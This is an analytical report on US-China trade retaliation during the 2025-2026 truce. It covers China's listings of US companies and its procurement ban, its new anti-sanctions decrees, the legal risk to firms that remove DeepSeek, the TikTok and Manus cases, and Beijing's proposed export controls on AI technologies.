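The ministry began to put American companies on the list in January 2025. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), it added 16 in April 2025, during the tariff fight. The truce has suspended the restrictions on those 16. During the suspension, exporters may apply for ordinary licences to supply them, and the ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements. Exporters are still generally banned from supplying the 10 companies listed in June 2026, with licences granted only as exceptions.

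China has also used the list against entities from Japan and the European Union. It listed 20 Japanese entities in February 2026 and put another 20 on a separate watch list, according to a client note by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026). CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* reports that China added 20 more Japanese names to each list a week after the American listings. On 23 July the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong over Russia, and the next day the ministry listed 14 EU entities (MOFCOM (2026)). The June reply to Washington likewise listed companies in return for listed companies, but the numbers matched less exactly, with 56 names against the Pentagon's 65.

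### What was new about the purchasing ban

The Finance Ministry's ban changed less than it appears to, because Chinese public bodies already had to favour domestic goods. Under Article 10 of the Government Procurement Law, in force since 2003, they must buy Chinese products unless, for example, they cannot get what they need in China or will use it abroad. CISTEC also describes guidelines from March 2024 for phasing American processors out of government computers. The new ban matters mostly where a Chinese agency would otherwise have had grounds to import from one of the 46 companies.

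The exemption for US-invested companies in China is consistent with a promise the Finance Ministry made in 2021, when it told public bodies to treat goods made in China equally, whether the manufacturer was Chinese or foreign-owned, except in purchases involving national security or state secrets. Including the companies' Chinese operations in the ban would have undermined that promise while Beijing was trying to keep foreign investors.

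China had already used government purchasing to retaliate against Europe. In June 2025 the EU barred Chinese companies from public tenders for medical devices worth more than €5 million. The following month, China's Finance Ministry excluded EU companies from government purchases of medical devices above 45 million yuan. Geopolitechs says the June 2026 notice was the first time China had used this tool against American companies, and interprets it as a warning to those outside the defence industry that still sell to Chinese public bodies.

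### What the measures cost the companies

No published figures show what any of the 56 lost, but most of the 46 companies on the purchasing list probably lost nothing. The United States has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, so Lockheed Martin was not selling missiles to China. Many of the 46 were also already under Chinese sanctions. Oceaneering and Teledyne FLIR do some business in China, but Geopolitechs believes government purchases are a small part of it.

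The export ban could do more harm, because a company can depend on Chinese parts without selling anything in China. The two rare earth firms seem fairly safe, since both say they have largely stopped buying equipment and materials from China. According to Adamas Intelligence's *China blacklists MP Materials and USA Rare Earth*, MP Materials' management had decided not to rely on China for critical supplies before the rare earth controls of April 2025.

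The three defence contractors may not have lost much either. CISTEC points out that if the 10 companies counted as military users, China's December 2024 ban already forbade exporters to supply them. The listing would make the most difference to a company with both military and civilian customers. For example, a drone maker that might have obtained a licence before June for magnets to use in a model for police forces or farmers would need an exception after the listing.

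Trivium China thinks the ban may affect some of the drone makers and their suppliers, although they were already under pressure to move their supply chains out of China. Finding new suppliers takes time. Adamas Intelligence cites a US-China Business Council survey from February and March 2026 of 38 companies affected by China's mineral controls. Of these, 29% had moved to suppliers outside China and 47% were still looking for a workable alternative. Some types of magnet were almost impossible to get.

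SMM's *China Hits Back* (2026), an analysis from a metals information service, treats the measures as more than symbolic and argues that the export ban threatens American defence and rare earth projects with higher costs and delays. This could be right if the companies depend, perhaps without knowing it, on Chinese parts several steps down their supply chains. The argument is less convincing for MP Materials, which had more than a year's head start on the ban.

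On 24 June the ministry also announced a website and hotline, open from 1 July, where people can report breaches of the controls on strategic minerals for a reward. Adamas Intelligence considers this more important than the listings. If the reporting system stops traders from rerouting minerals through third countries, it could reduce supplies to far more companies than the 10 on the list.

### The American response

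Washington did not take the companies off its list. The Pentagon's ban on direct purchases took effect on 30 June as planned, and at the end of July Kobes and colleagues were still telling defence contractors to check their supply chains for Alibaba and BYD. The Pentagon had removed ten others from the list on 8 June, before China retaliated, and said it did so because they did not operate in the United States.

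Among the listed companies, WuXi AppTec sued on 11 June and Alibaba on 23 June, a day after Beijing retaliated. According to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government (2026), Alibaba's complaint says that it met Pentagon officials in January to explain its business, and that on 13 February the Pentagon published a list with its name on it and withdrew it in less than an hour. Alibaba says it repeatedly asked for the evidence against it and got no answer. It argues that the listing is arbitrary and violates its constitutional rights. American judges usually give the Pentagon wide latitude in these cases, and the department has so far defended its use of the list successfully, according to WilmerHale.

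American industry saw the listings as a reason to rely less on Chinese minerals, not as a reason for the Pentagon to back down. A spokesman for the National Mining Association told S&P Global that they were a reminder of "the urgency of defanging China's mineral weapon". Five days before the listings, the G7 countries had set a target of getting no more than 60% of their rare earth and magnet imports from any single country outside the group by 2030.

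Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences described the measures as a "deterrence mechanism" that would make Washington think twice about further sanctions (Wang, 2026, *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms*). DHS nonetheless signed the DeepSeek order on 24 July, 32 days after China retaliated.

The June measures did not break the truce, and neither government has since given them up in a deal. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) finds that the United States had added no names to its main export blacklist since October 2025, so this restraint began well before China retaliated. China's November extension of its truce commitments covered the 16 companies listed in April 2025 but not the 10 listed in June. Global Trade Alert gives no end date for the export ban or the purchasing ban, and there is no sign that China has lifted either.

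### How far the parallel with DeepSeek goes

In June, China retaliated during the truce without changing tariffs or reviving the measures it had suspended. This disproves one reassuring argument about the DeepSeek threat, that Beijing will not retaliate while the truce lasts. The China Daily editorial *Justified countermeasures against unilateral US practices a stern warning* (2026) presents the response as restrained, saying that China stopped short of "sweeping market exclusions or financial penalties".

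The American measures are also alike in substance. Both restrict what the US government buys, and both extend to other companies' products, though the DeepSeek order did so immediately and the Pentagon's ban will only do so in 2027. By adding Alibaba and Baidu to the list, the Pentagon stopped its contractors from using two large Chinese AI developers' products in their work for it, much as the DeepSeek order did on the civilian side. The Finance Ministry could now respond in kind with a one-page notice, since it has a model to copy.

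But the Pentagon's update was a much bigger provocation. It labeled dozens of companies, in several of the industries Beijing most wants to promote, as military companies, which can drive away customers and shareholders around the world. DHS barred only DeepSeek, a privately owned company that gives most of its models away, and did not accuse it of working for the Chinese military. The DHS order also doesn't expose DeepSeek to a possible ban on American investment, as a 1260H listing can.

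A matching reply would also be harder to design than the one in June. Beijing could then answer a list of supposed Chinese military companies with a list of American defense companies, most of which had no Chinese sales to lose. DeepSeek's American counterparts are AI developers whose chatbots China already keeps out. To make a purchasing ban hurt, the Finance Ministry would have to name American technology companies that still sell to Chinese public bodies, and probably drop the exemption for their Chinese subsidiaries. That would be a more serious step than any it took in June, and it would answer a less serious American one.

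Beijing took 14 days to retaliate against the Pentagon's list, but it had not announced a reply to the DeepSeek order more than six weeks after DHS published it.

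## August 2026: the reply to the drone ban, and the new sanctions rules

Six weeks after its reply to the Pentagon, Beijing retaliated again while the trade truce was in force. On 5 August 2026 the Commerce Ministry and China's market regulator announced a package that put seven American organisations on the countermeasures list and made it harder to ship drones and their parts to the United States. The listings matter for the DeepSeek dispute because they rely on a law that lets Beijing punish private organisations for helping a foreign government carry out its restrictions. Regulations China has issued since April widen that power.

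### What China was answering

The ministry named two American agencies. One was the FCC, which banned imports of new drone models in December 2025 and later exempted some of them. In the last days of July 2026 it also banned new foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters. The July bans apply to equipment from any foreign country, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China announces countermeasures against Washington*, an Associated Press report, describes them as in effect aimed at China. The ministry also objected to the number of such steps. Its spokesperson said that FCC measures since the Busan meeting had covered telecoms operators, testing laboratories, drones and consumer routers, according to China Services Info.

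On 31 July the other agency, DHS, acting for an interagency task force on forced labour, added 43 Chinese companies to the import blacklist under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. American customs officers presume that a listed company's goods involve forced labour and stop them at the border unless the importer can show otherwise. The list grew from 144 companies to 187, its largest single expansion, according to the Shenzhen city government's trade bulletin of 10 August. The new companies included the snack maker Chacha Food, several aluminium producers and the electrical equipment maker TBEA.

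### The measures of 5 August

| Chinese measure | Who or what it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Ministry Order No. 2 | Six US organisations that the ministry accused of supporting sanctions over Xinjiang | Nobody in China may do business or cooperate with them |
| Commerce Ministry Order No. 3 | Compliance Testing LLC, which it accused of helping the FCC | The same ban |
| Announcement No. 34 | Drones, key parts and related technology already on China's dual-use control list | Strict case-by-case review of every export to the United States |
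| Announcement No. 33 | Imported printers and copiers that run foreign system software | National security investigation |
| Market regulator's notice | Inspections of factories that make goods with China's compulsory safety mark | Chinese certifiers may no longer hire US-based bodies for follow-up visits |

The six organisations in the first order were Applied DNA Sciences, Stratum Reservoir, Altana Technologies, the Responsible Business Alliance, Verite Group and Human Rights in China. None of them had imposed sanctions. Altana makes software that maps supply chains, and Applied DNA Sciences has tested cotton to find where it was grown, so their work can help American officials or importers detect goods from Xinjiang. Human Rights in China is an advocacy group in New York. Beijing could not usefully sanction the customs service, so it targeted organisations that it said had helped.

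The ban covers any organisation or individual in China. The law firm CMS warns foreign investors in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) that their Chinese subsidiaries must obey it. For example, a clothing brand's Shanghai office may no longer order a cotton test from Applied DNA Sciences, even if its New York head office still does. Unlike the export control list, which stops only dual-use goods, the ban also covers services and advice. But the ministry used only part of its powers, and neither order froze assets or barred anyone from entering China.

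Unlike the June ban, which cut off ten named American entities, the drone measure affects every American buyer but forbids nothing outright. Exporters must go through a full review for each sale and can't use any of the ministry's simplified licensing. The ministry gave no end date. Washington had already kept most new Chinese drones out of the country, so the measure probably matters more to American manufacturers that still depend on Chinese parts.

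China justified its investigation of imported printers with an argument that American officials often use. The ministry said that imported machines with foreign system software "may" affect national security, without describing an incident or a flaw. It defined such software as drivers and embedded programs that foreigners develop, test or maintain, which would cover Japanese machines as well as American ones. CMS calls the investigation the first on national security that China has opened under its foreign trade rules, and expects it to take up to 12 months. It could end in anything from no action to a restriction on imports.

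The last measure resembles the FCC's restrictions on Chinese testing laboratories. American factories that make certified electronics for the Chinese market will have to bring in inspectors from outside the United States. This will raise their costs, but they can still sell in China.

A day later, China's Cybersecurity Review Office opened a review of the products that Palo Alto Networks sells in China, according to the Shenzhen bulletin of 17 August. The same procedure led to the ban on Micron. The timing makes the review look like another part of the reply, although the office did not call it a countermeasure and Chinese companies had already been told privately to replace products from security firms including Palo Alto.

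The United States kept the measures China had complained about, and by mid-August it had also put tariffs of up to 100% on imported drones.

### Retaliation weeks before a summit

Xi was due in Washington in September, so both governments had a reason to avoid a quarrel. The security company ZeroFox judged at the time that the August measures were unlikely to restart the trade war of 2025. It noted that China had opened two trade investigations in March, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The September visit also went ahead, and the two governments extended the truce.

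So an upcoming summit does not stop Beijing from retaliating, though it may limit how severely it does so. The package did not change tariffs, revived none of the measures that China had suspended, and named no American company with a large business in China. Beijing's willingness to retaliate before a summit in August also weakens one explanation for the lack of a reply to the DeepSeek order, that Beijing held back because Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen four weeks after it threatened countermeasures.

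### The laws behind the countermeasures

China had few laws of this kind before 2020. It now has several that overlap, and a company may have to deal with more than one ministry over the same decision.

| Rule | Who decides | What they can impose | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking rules, January 2021 | An interagency group led by the Commerce Ministry | Orders not to obey a foreign law; warnings and fines for disobeying the order | Chinese citizens and organisations |
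| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, June 2021 | Government departments, including the Foreign and Commerce Ministries | Entry bans, asset freezes, bans on dealings | Organisations and individuals in China |
| Decree 834 on supply chains, April 2026 | Government departments, through an interagency mechanism | Investigations, trade and investment bans, visa suspensions | Foreign companies that deal with Chinese ones |
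| Decree 835 on foreign jurisdiction, April 2026 | Justice Ministry, with other departments | A ban on carrying out a foreign measure; a "malicious entity list" with its own sanctions | Any organisation or individual, in China or abroad |
| Decree 841 on entry and exit, in force since September 2026 | Commerce Ministry and others for exit; visa and immigration authorities for entry | Exit bans on Chinese citizens; refusal of visas or entry to listed foreigners | The individuals concerned |

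**The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law** is the basis of the countermeasures list. The State Council's 2025 rules for implementing it allow departments to list foreigners who "implement, assist or support" acts that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests. Departments may also act when a foreign state uses its own laws to contain China and imposes discriminatory restrictions on Chinese organisations. They can freeze assets including cash, shares, intellectual property and unpaid invoices. According to Trivium China's *State Council bolsters anti-sanctions law* (2025), the rules make the law easier to enforce.

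The Foreign Ministry also uses the law. It sanctioned American companies and individuals over arms sales to Taiwan on 26 December 2025, two months into the truce. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* describes the effect as largely symbolic, because arms companies sell little in China.

A company with real business in China has more to fear from the courts. The law lets a Chinese party sue anyone who harms it by carrying out foreign sanctions, as Morrison Foerster's *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展* (2026) explains, and several Chinese courts have accepted such suits this year. CMS describes a model case that China's Supreme People's Court published in June. A Singaporean shipping company had refused to deliver goods worth about 5 million yuan and sent them back to Shanghai because the sender was under foreign sanctions. The buyer, a Hong Kong company,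 sued. Singaporean law governed the contract, but the Shanghai Maritime Court applied the Chinese law, ruled that the sanctions did not excuse the shipping company and ordered it to pay for the loss.

**The blocking rules** of January 2021 have a narrower purpose. Under Article 2 of the Commerce Ministry's text, they apply when a foreign law improperly stops Chinese people or companies from doing normal business with a third country. A Chinese company in that position must report the restriction within 30 days. The ministry can then forbid compliance with the foreign law, and can exempt a company that applies and explains why it needs to comply. Anyone harmed by compliance can sue for damages.

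The ministry issued its first order under these rules in May 2026, after five years in which they had mostly been a warning. It told companies in China not to comply with the sanctions the US had imposed on five Chinese refineries over Iranian oil. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* calls this China's move from "paper rules" to "practical enforcement".

**Decree 835** removes the requirement of a third country. The Justice Ministry decides whether a foreign measure is "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", roughly, a state applying its law to conduct it has no good reason to regulate. If it is, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so. Foreigners who promote it or take part in it can be put on the malicious entity list. Possible consequences for them include deportation, frozen assets and a ban on receiving data from China, according to the law firm Han Kun.

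The Justice Ministry has used the decree twice, both times against EU investigations into foreign subsidies. The first, in May, was on behalf of Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the second, in August, was on behalf of the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy a German electronics chain. In both cases the ministry objected to European officials investigating Chinese entities across borders and forbade anyone to assist them. A Chinese subsidiary that hands over the documents could therefore be breaking Chinese law, while refusing could put the company in trouble in Europe.

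**Decree 834** covers companies that disrupt Chinese supply chains. One article lets the government investigate a foreign company that breaks off normal dealings with Chinese firms or discriminates against them, question its staff and copy its files, according to CISTEC. Another covers unlawful collection of information about supply chains in China. In *When Compliance Becomes the Offense*, Nye (2026) calls the two articles an "enforcement trap" for multinationals. American law may require an importer to check a Chinese supplier for forced labour and to drop it if it fails the check. The check could break the rule on collecting information, and dropping the supplier could break the rule on ending normal dealings.

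The German law firm GvW's *State Council Order No. 834* (2026) puts less weight on the penalties, which mostly overlap with those China already had. It describes the main change as the wider range of conduct that can now trigger them. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) interprets the new rules as covering "discriminatory de-risking", meaning a company's decision to rely less on China in a way that Beijing considers unfair.

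Since 15 September, **Decree 841** has expressly authorised officials to refuse visas or entry to foreigners on the countermeasures, unreliable entity or malicious entity lists. They can also stop a Chinese citizen from leaving after a breach of export or technology rules that might endanger national industrial or technological security, even if no damage has occurred. The Shenzhen bulletin of 10 August points out that this exit ban has no maximum length, while bans for document fraud or crimes abroad last between six months and three years. Officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but not in national security cases or criminal investigations.

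### The American warning and China's answer

On 30 November the State Department, DHS and the US Trade Representative published a joint advisory on six of the decrees. Stan (2026), in *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, quotes its conclusion that they mark "a significant deterioration in China's investment climate". Besides the three April and September decrees above, the agencies objected to:

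- Decree 837, which restricts Chinese investment abroad and transfers of technology, data and technical staff
- Decree 839, which can penalise companies for moving their supplies of critical minerals away from China
- Decree 842, which makes it easier to challenge foreign chip designs' legal protection and lets the state license a design without its owner's consent in a national emergency.

The agencies complained mainly that a company can now face prosecution, lawsuits or asset seizures in China for obeying American law. They wrote that American companies "should not have to choose" between compliance and protecting their people and investments from retaliation, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Heightened China Business Risks* (2026). They advised companies to consult lawyers, review their dependence on Chinese suppliers and think carefully before sending staff to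 China. The advisory imposed no new sanctions, as Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning* (2026) notes. A senior State Department official said the agencies had not coordinated it with Trump's meetings with Xi.

In its reply of 1 December, the Commerce Ministry said the rules are defensive, target no particular country and draw on other countries' laws. According to Jiemian News, the ministry also said that companies operating lawfully in China have nothing to worry about. It cited a 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council in which 92% of companies were profitable in China and 84% expected stable or rising revenue that year. Those figures help explain why few companies are leaving, but they are little help in judging the risk of a lawsuit or an exit ban, which would hit a few companies very hard.

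The ministry is right that such rules have foreign precedents. The European Union has forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions since 1996, and American law bars companies from joining some foreign boycotts. Washington also contributes to the conflict it complains about by applying its sanctions abroad. But the European statute lists the American laws it blocks, so companies can look them up, whereas Decree 835 leaves the choice of what to block to the State Council's "rule-of-law department". According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, that is in practice the Justice Ministry.

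Some observers think the advisory exaggerated how much had changed. Han Lin of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, said the decrees codify powers the government has long had, according to ABC News' *Foreign executives' concerns grow over China as US warns of risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) presents Decree 835 as an example of restraint. Companies can plan more easily around a published rule with an exemption procedure than around a telephone call from an official. But the ministry's assurance to law-abiding companies doesn't help a company that cannot obey both Chinese and American law.

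### Whether a company could be punished for removing DeepSeek

The DeepSeek order could put an American contractor in that position. The contractor has to keep DeepSeek out of what it supplies to federal agencies, and it may have customers, staff or factories in China.

The most relevant provision is Article 6 of Decree 835. In the translation of Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), no organisation or individual "may implement or assist in implementing foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction measures". On a literal reading, a contractor that deletes a DeepSeek model to satisfy DHS is implementing a foreign measure. The word "extraterritorial" is a problem for Beijing, because the Justice Ministry must consider whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct it is regulating, and few connections are closer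 than a government's connection to the software on its own computers. In both EU cases, officials sought information about Chinese entities across a border, whereas the DeepSeek order mostly governs purchases by American agencies in the United States.

The connection becomes weaker when the work takes place in China. Suppose an American software company tells its programmers in Shenzhen to remove a retrained DeepSeek model from a product for a federal client. If the Justice Ministry had declared the DHS order improper, the Shenzhen office could not follow that instruction without breaking the decree. It could apply for an exemption, which Article 6 offers to Chinese citizens and organisations with a genuine need. A subsidiary registered in China would presumably qualify, but the American parent would not. The simplest solution would be to have programmers in the United States make the change.

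It is also unclear when the ban on compliance begins. Under Article 6 the ministry "may" announce that it has found a measure improper, but the sentence that forbids compliance does not mention an announcement. A strict official could argue that a company should have recognised an improper measure for itself. In practice, the ministry announced its finding in both EU cases. The American agencies counted only those two uses of the decree in their advisory, which they published six weeks after the DeepSeek order became public.

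Beijing could also use Decree 834 or the unreliable entity list, because neither depends on extraterritorial reach. The ministry could accuse a company of cutting ties with a Chinese firm or discriminating against it, as it did with Illumina. For such an accusation, the rules for the list require serious harm to the Chinese firm's lawful rights and interests. Under Decree 834, the discrimination must cause substantial harm, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). Cancelling a paid DeepSeek account at least ends a transaction, but deleting a free copy of the model does not, since the company probably never had a contract with DeepSeek. Beijing could still call the deletion discrimination, but it would struggle to show serious harm to a firm that was earning nothing from the user.

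The same problem would limit a lawsuit. DeepSeek could try to sue an American contractor in a Chinese court under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, and the Shanghai shipping case suggests that the judges would not accept the DHS order as an excuse. But DeepSeek would have to put a value on lost downloads, while the buyer in the shipping case had lost goods with a known price.

The August listings suggest that a different group of companies is at risk. Beijing listed organisations it accused of helping the US government, not the importers that had stopped buying from Xinjiang. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets the ministry do this without first finding that a measure is extraterritorial. In the DeepSeek dispute, the nearest equivalents would be a firm that scans federal suppliers' software for DeepSeek code, or one whose research DHS cited in its notice. The ministry has already called the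 order a discriminatory restriction, which is one of the grounds for countermeasures under that law. It uses the phrase too often for this to be a sign of a plan, but it could act without changing how it describes the order.

A small American firm with no business in China would lose little from a listing except access to Chinese suppliers and visas. A large technology company that sells to both governments has much more to lose. Its lawyers would probably advise it to remove DeepSeek only from the products it sells to federal agencies and to record its security reasons, to make it harder for Beijing to accuse it of boycotting a Chinese company worldwide.

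## Keeping Chinese technology at home: TikTok, Manus and the 2026 export list

Beijing can also respond to foreign pressure by refusing to let Chinese technology leave the country. In 2020 it claimed a say in the sale of the video app TikTok, and in 2026 it made Meta give up the AI agent company Manus. It then proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some of the large language models that companies such as DeepSeek build.

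### The catalogue and its licences

China's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted for export dates from 2001. The Commerce Ministry draws it up with the Ministry of Science and Technology, separately from the control list for dual-use goods. "Export" here includes selling or licensing a patent, sharing a trade secret and providing technical services, whether through a sale, an investment or a joint project. A company can therefore export technology by selling a subsidiary that owns code, even if nothing goes through customs.

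Nobody may export a technology on the prohibited list. A company that wants to export a restricted one needs a licence. It first applies to the commerce authorities, who assess the technology together with the science authorities and have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent, valid for three years. The company may begin substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer and sign a contract only after it receives this letter. It must then submit the signed contract, and the authorities have another 15 working days to decide on the licence. The contract takes effect when they grant the licence. For technologies on neither list, a company only has to register its contract.

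Officials can therefore stop a deal before the two sides have agreed a price.

The ministries revise the catalogue as Chinese industry advances. The July 2025 revision was the fourth, according to *輸出禁止・輸出制限技術目録の改正* (2025), a report from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. It restricted technology for making battery cathodes and lifted restrictions on some architectural techniques, according to CGTN's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). In December 2023 the ministries banned exports of technology for making rare earth magnets, so foreign companies trying to replace Chinese magnets cannot buy the Chinese technology for making them.

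### TikTok's recommendation algorithm

On 6 August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on American dealings with TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to start in 45 days. Eight days later he ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Microsoft and Oracle were interested in buying it.

On 28 August, during the talks, the two Chinese ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. They added 23 restricted technologies, including "personalised information push services based on data analysis". This describes the software that chooses TikTok users' next video based on what they have watched. The ministries did not name ByteDance, but Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Xinhua that the company should study the new list and consider whether to suspend its negotiations. ByteDance said it would comply with the rules.

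Putting the algorithm on the restricted list was more useful to Beijing than prohibiting its export. Requiring a licence let Beijing wait and set its terms, whereas a prohibition would have ruled out every buyer. An American buyer of TikTok could no longer count on getting the algorithm that made the app so popular.

The 2020 sale never took place. American courts blocked Trump's ban, and President Biden withdrew it in June 2021. But the catalogue entry remained. In March 2023, when the Biden administration was pressing ByteDance to sell, China's Commerce Ministry said it would firmly oppose a forced sale and that any sale would involve exporting technology, which required Chinese approval. In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned.

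In early April 2025 the White House and a group of investors were close to a deal on TikTok. After Trump announced his global tariffs, ByteDance told the White House that Beijing would not approve the sale until the two governments had discussed the tariffs. Trump also blamed the tariffs for the delay. Beijing was now using its control over TikTok's recommendation algorithm to bargain over trade in general.

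The two governments agreed on a framework in Madrid that September, and China announced its preliminary finding against Nvidia during the same talks. Chinese officials said that the framework included licensing the algorithm and that their government would review the technology export under Chinese law. The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15% of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The new company is retraining the algorithm on American users' data, while ByteDance still owns the original.

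The TikTok deal met Washington's main demand, a company under American control that holds American users' data. Beijing changed the deal from a sale of the algorithm into a licence and delayed it until the wider trade talks were going better. It could not do the same with DeepSeek's existing models, because anyone can already download their weights, whereas TikTok's buyers needed an algorithm that ByteDance had kept secret.

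### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as researching a market or building a website. A start-up with Chinese founders launched it in March 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese current affairs magazine South Wind Window. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain after the purchase.

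In January 2026, less than two weeks after the announcement, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with the rules on export controls, technology exports and investment abroad. Those rules all concern what leaves China, but Beijing eventually stopped the deal under a law on foreign investment coming into the country. In April the state planning agency's office that reviews such investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it.

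The security review rules date from January 2021. They apply when a foreign investor gains control of a business in China in a sensitive field, including important information technology. If the office prohibits a deal that the parties have already completed, they must sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. The parties cannot appeal the office's decision.

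Using these rules against a company based in Singapore required a broad view of what counts as investment in China. South Wind Window describes Manus as technology developed in China and sold to an American giant through a Singapore shell company. Critics at Fudan University called this going abroad "after a bath", meaning the company had washed off its Chinese origins. On that view, the technology is still Chinese even after the company moves its headquarters.

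Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again. Beijing had wanted this outcome, but it came eight months after Meta announced the purchase. By then Meta could have learned a good deal about how Manus worked, and ending the deal would not remove that knowledge. Beijing therefore had a strong reason to want notice before technology left the country. South Wind Window credits the case with helping to shape the new export rules.

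Beijing has not presented the Manus decision as retaliation, and the aim of protecting Chinese technology is enough to explain it. But the trade truce did not stop Beijing from ordering the reversal of an American company's purchase only weeks before Trump visited Beijing.

### The proposal of 16 October 2026

The two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 of them as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Twenty-three are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. The controls mostly do not cover products made with the technologies, so a Chinese company could sell a finished AI chip abroad without a licence for the design.

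The main AI entries, as South Wind Window and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describe them, are:

| Technology | Proposed rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven malicious code | Prohibited | Technology for generating malicious software and altering it |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited | Models of any size |
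| Agents for sensitive state uses | Prohibited | High-performance agents made mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Other large models | Restricted | Models trained on "important data", and core technology of models that used at least 10²⁶ operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten |
| Other high-performance agents | Restricted | Technology for planning at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents or using at least 200 outside tools, with minimum success rates |
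| Real-time decision systems | Restricted | Systems that meet several tests together, including beating 90% of people at standard games |
| AI-assisted search for software flaws | Restricted | Technology for finding vulnerabilities |
| Chip design | Restricted | Advanced AI processors, flash memory and working memory |
| Computing clusters | Restricted | Networking, scheduling and fault tolerance for clusters of at least 10,000 accelerator cards |
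| Information processing | Restricted | Includes voiceprint recognition |

"Important data" and the more sensitive "core data" are categories in Chinese data law. Core data concerns matters such as national security and vital parts of the economy. Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training.

The ministry gave the risk of misuse as its main reason for the AI controls. A criminal group could use technology that writes and disguises malicious software to attack power grids or government networks. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says Anthropic's Mythos model had made Beijing worry about AI-driven cyberattacks. The risk of misuse fits the two entries on hacking but poorly explains the controls on memory chip design. South Wind Window says the chip entries are mainly there to stop foreign companies from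 obtaining Chinese designs through joint ventures. These entries could apply to Huawei's chip designers and the memory maker CXMT.

Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from a social media account run by Chinese state television, contrasts the proposal with American controls that sort countries by how much Washington trusts them. It argues that China relies on objective technical measurements. This overstates the difference. The proposal promises easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appeared in the Biden administration's January 2025 rules on exporting closed AI models, which the Trump administration dropped before companies had to comply.

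### What happens to open-weight models

The ministries left out technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. South Wind Window puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, below the threshold of 2 trillion, but places it among the ten most capable models in the world, which alone would make it a restricted technology. The controls would still not apply, because DeepSeek has published the full weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. The open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, both above 2 trillion parameters, would be exempt for the same reason. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above the threshold but would not be exempt, because it is closed.

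Future open models would be in a weaker position. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), developers that release one could get an automatic licence. The ministry says they could in practice export as soon as they report. But they would still need a licence, and officials could later slow approvals or attach conditions. A developer that had trained a model on core data presumably could not release it.

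For closed models, the rules depend on how the customer gets access:

| How a foreign customer uses a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website, online software or an API, a connection that lets programs use the model | Outside the controls |
| As a small version running on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
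| Installed on other computers abroad | Export licence |

Most of DeepSeek's foreign use would therefore continue as before. But a Chinese company would have to apply before installing a powerful closed model in a foreign bank's data centre, or before selling the Gulf states a complete 10,000-card computing centre with its management software.

### A draft with one rule already in force

The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November, and the ministries set no date for a final version. They took almost a year to finish the revision they proposed in December 2022, and more than six months to finish the one they proposed in January 2025. At either pace, the new entries would not take effect before spring 2027.

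The ministries imposed one requirement at once. Since 16 October, exporters of listed technologies have had to register each export beforehand, according to the announcement, which Xinhua published in full. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and deals that put a technology's owner under foreign control, including deals that are unfinished. The exporter must report who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price. Meta's purchase of Manus closely fits the third category, and under this rule officials would have known about such a sale before it closed.

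Registration has not stopped open releases so far. A week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered, then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The DeepSeek model was probably the one released a couple of days before DHS published its order.

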